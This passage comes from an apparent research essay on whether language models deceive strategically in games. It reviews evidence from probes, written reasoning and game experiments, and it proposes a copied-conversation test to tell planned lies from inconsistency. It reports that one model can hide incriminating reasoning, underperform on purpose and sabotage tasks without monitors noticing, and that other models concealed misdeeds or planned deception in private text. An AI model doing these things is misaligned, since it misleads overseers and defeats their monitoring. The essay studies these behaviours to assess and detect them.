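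The same direction detected deception with 89 per cent accuracy, but this does not establish that the written reasoning is unnecessary. The test combined threatening prompts, under which the model mostly lied, with permissive ones, under which it never did, so a detector that responded only to the threat could have scored well. The meaning of the direction that Lorè and colleagues removed is similarly uncertain.

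How far researchers can trust written reasoning also depends on the model, and at least one recent model's reasoning seems harder to trust than an earlier one's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast gives the control scores as 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for Sol. The Stack, another news site, quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, roughly how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

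When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors noticing. Most of these findings come from tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

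These results weaken the evidence from finding no plan to deceive more than the evidence from finding one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's false announcements are deliberate. The model writes down a plan to mislead in 80 per cent of the deliberate cases, and writes something similar by accident in 5 per cent of the others. If researchers find no such plan, the chance that a false announcement was deliberate falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If the model instead writes the plan down in only 30 per cent of the deliberate cases, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 42 per cent, although finding a plan still raises it to 86 per cent. Reasoning that contains no plan to deceive is therefore weaker evidence of honesty for a model such as Astra than for Sol.

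OpenAI says researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. According to Gizmodo, some OpenAI researchers had already helped write a 2025 paper that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" check.

### Whether beliefs about the rival guide the choice

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B said about a game, what researchers could read from their activations, and how they played. In the simplest game, a model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent that picked A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from past moves. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate that probability from the model's activations just before it moved, and also asked the model for its own estimate. They ran similar tests in a poker game with hidden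 cards and in The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide that.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tests. A model's activations can therefore contain better information about its opponent than its answers do. But in the test with the fixed probability, a predictor that used only past moves did nearly as well as the probe, so the activations may have contained little more than a count of those moves.

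These tests looked for facts about the game and the other players, such as their strategies and hidden cards. None looked for what an opponent believed about the model, although deception depends on those beliefs. If Ana wants to mislead Bo, she needs some idea of what he expects her to do, as well as what he usually does.

Even accurate information may have little influence on a model's choice. Sobotka and colleagues read a model's belief about its opponent from its activations and calculated the best reply to that belief. This reply would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of the matrix games. Llama's play covered only 34 per cent of the gap between random choice and the best possible play. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different opponent's strategy, the models' play moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials,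 compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models' preference for the letter A was part of the problem. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but were much less likely to choose B when B was best.

The models also became worse at updating their beliefs. By the tenth round of the matrix games, the correlation between their internal updates and ideal ones had fallen by more than half. That would make it harder for them to carry out a deception that depends on tracking a rival's trust over many rounds.

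The experiment didn't have players announce their intentions, so it doesn't directly test lying about plans. Newer models may also be better at acting on their beliefs. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. Still, the results suggest that a model could represent Bo's trust accurately but promise to cooperate for an unrelated reason. To show that it made the promise because of his trust, researchers would have to change what Bo could believe and check whether the promise changed too.

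### Role-play, leading prompts and recognised tests

A model in one of these games may simply be playing a part, but it can still intend to mislead a rival. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and it would be unusual for a player never to mislead anyone. Poker allows bluffing, and a player who bluffs still wants an opponent to believe something false. GPT-4 met Ward and colleagues' condition for intention even though its goal came from a prompt. However, the possibility that a model is playing a part does weaken any conclusion about how it would behave outside the game.

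In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave QwQ-32b a profession and a secret misdeed, asked it a question that might expose the misdeed, and had another model rate the answer's dishonesty from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.70 when the prompt allowed lying and 0.53 when it told the model to be honest. In one case, the model played a prison guard who smuggled contraband, and a user asked why inmates were getting drugs. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't mention its own smuggling, and in its answer it blamed gaps in the system. Wang and colleagues see this as emergent strategic deception. But they had given the model the secret in the prompt and told it that the user didn't know, so the model may have been staying in character.

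Casey and colleagues argue that any disposition to deceive that models acquire in training is unlikely to be specific to one game. That is reasonable, but a game alone can't establish that a model has such a disposition rather than skill at playing a deceiver.

Another objection is that the prompts encourage agents to write one thing in private and another in public. The clearest example is an early study, *Effect of Private Deliberation* (Poje, Brcic and colleagues, 2024), which let one agent in a repeated game write private thoughts inside double curly brackets. The program removed these thoughts before passing the agent's text to its opponent. The prompt told this agent to outsmart its opponent, and in private the agent considered each of its two options and then planned how to deceive the opponent in its public text. The researchers ran ten series of 15 rounds between this agent and one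 that could write only in public, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The private agent did better than the public agent in every round of Chicken and slightly better in the game where one player prefers the opera and the other the fight. In a game where both players wanted the same outcome, the two agents played alike. Only the private agent was told to reason step by step, so its advantage may have had nothing to do with secrecy. Poje and colleagues were using private text to help a model play better, and they asked it for a deception strategy, so their results can't show that the model came up with the idea of deceiving anyone.

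Permission to lie doesn't always lead a model to lie, though. QwQ-32b never lied when the prompt merely said that it could, whereas permission made false announcements more common in Bhandary and colleagues' war game. The models and tasks differed, but one likely reason is that a model could gain by misleading a neighbour in the war game, while QwQ-32b had nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

Casey and colleagues found frequent deception without asking for it, but they told the informed agent that its information was secret, which encourages silence if not lying. They point out that many deployed systems also have a goal and private information. This is a good reason to study such prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the concealment came from the word "secret".

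A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, or it might betray because the set-up seems to call for it, so a test could understate or overstate how much the model normally deceives. Most of the prompts discussed here openly describe a game, so the model has little to detect. Shi and colleagues hid the game inside a story about a settlement and still found deception. Sobotka and colleagues' findings about internal and stated beliefs also held when they presented the matrix games as financial decisions and The Chameleon as a shared channel with a corporate spy.

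A model may not treat a situation as real even if the story is realistic. Researchers can check its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that it believes the story if it can control what it writes there.

### An experiment to separate planning from inconsistency

A model that makes false announcements to mislead its rival should make fewer of them when they can't affect what the rival believes, while a model that is merely inconsistent should make just as many. *Lying to Win*, which studies deception in a game of 20 Questions, copies the conversation at the point where the object is to be identified and compares the parallel versions. The same technique could help to keep everything else the same when comparing announcements that can affect the rival's beliefs with those that can't.

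In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the model could write its private plan before the program copies the conversation. Each copy would then contain the same plan but a different statement about who will read the announcement. The table shows what to expect when the model plans to defect.

| What the program tells the model | False promises if the aim is to mislead | False promises if the model is inconsistent |
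|---|---|---|
| **The rival will read the announcement before choosing** | Common | Common |
| **Nobody will read it** | Rare | Equally common |
| **The rival will read it but has already seen the private plan** | Rare | Equally common |

The last version matters because a message can influence someone without deceiving them, as an order or a request does. If the rival already knows the plan, a false promise can't mislead them about it. In Payne's crisis game, signals arrive too late to affect the rival's current move, so a similar comparison would have to measure the effect over later turns.

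Sahbane and colleagues made a related change while training simple agents. When they removed the signaller's ability to influence the other player in the war game, the signaller learned to retreat when weak. In another of their games, the signaller could earn points only through influence, so removing that influence left it with nothing to learn. Cheap talk has the same problem. If Bo never reads Ana's announcement, she earns the same whether it is true or false, so even a calculating liar has no reason to switch to the truth.

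A small bonus for accurate announcements would solve this. Suppose Ana plans to defect and gets an extra 0.5 points if her announcement matches her action. Bo cooperates half the time after reading a promise to cooperate and never after reading a warning that she will defect. With the payoffs used earlier, a false promise earns her 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points on average, and an honest warning earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If Bo can't read the announcement, honesty earns her 0.5 points more whatever he does, so a model that lies to influence him should tell the truth in that case.

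Suppose the researchers make 100 copies for each version, and the model makes a false promise in 60 of them when the rival will read the announcement. If it does so in 55 when nobody will read it, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14, which is no evidence of planning. With 10 false promises instead of 55, the difference would be 50 points with a margin of about 11.

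The wording needs care because a change to the prompt can alter more than the researcher intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." It is more likely that the added sentence drew attention to the danger than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4, as their test literally implies. Telling a model that nobody will read its announcement could likewise make it respond as if it were being tested. The researchers could check for this by adding an equally odd but irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that a clerk will or will not file a copy.

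A model playing the part of a liar would probably pass this test too, since a convincing liar has no reason to lie when nobody will hear it. To find out whether the behaviour extends beyond games, researchers would have to make the same comparison in ordinary work, such as a negotiation in which the model reports to one party and writes to another.
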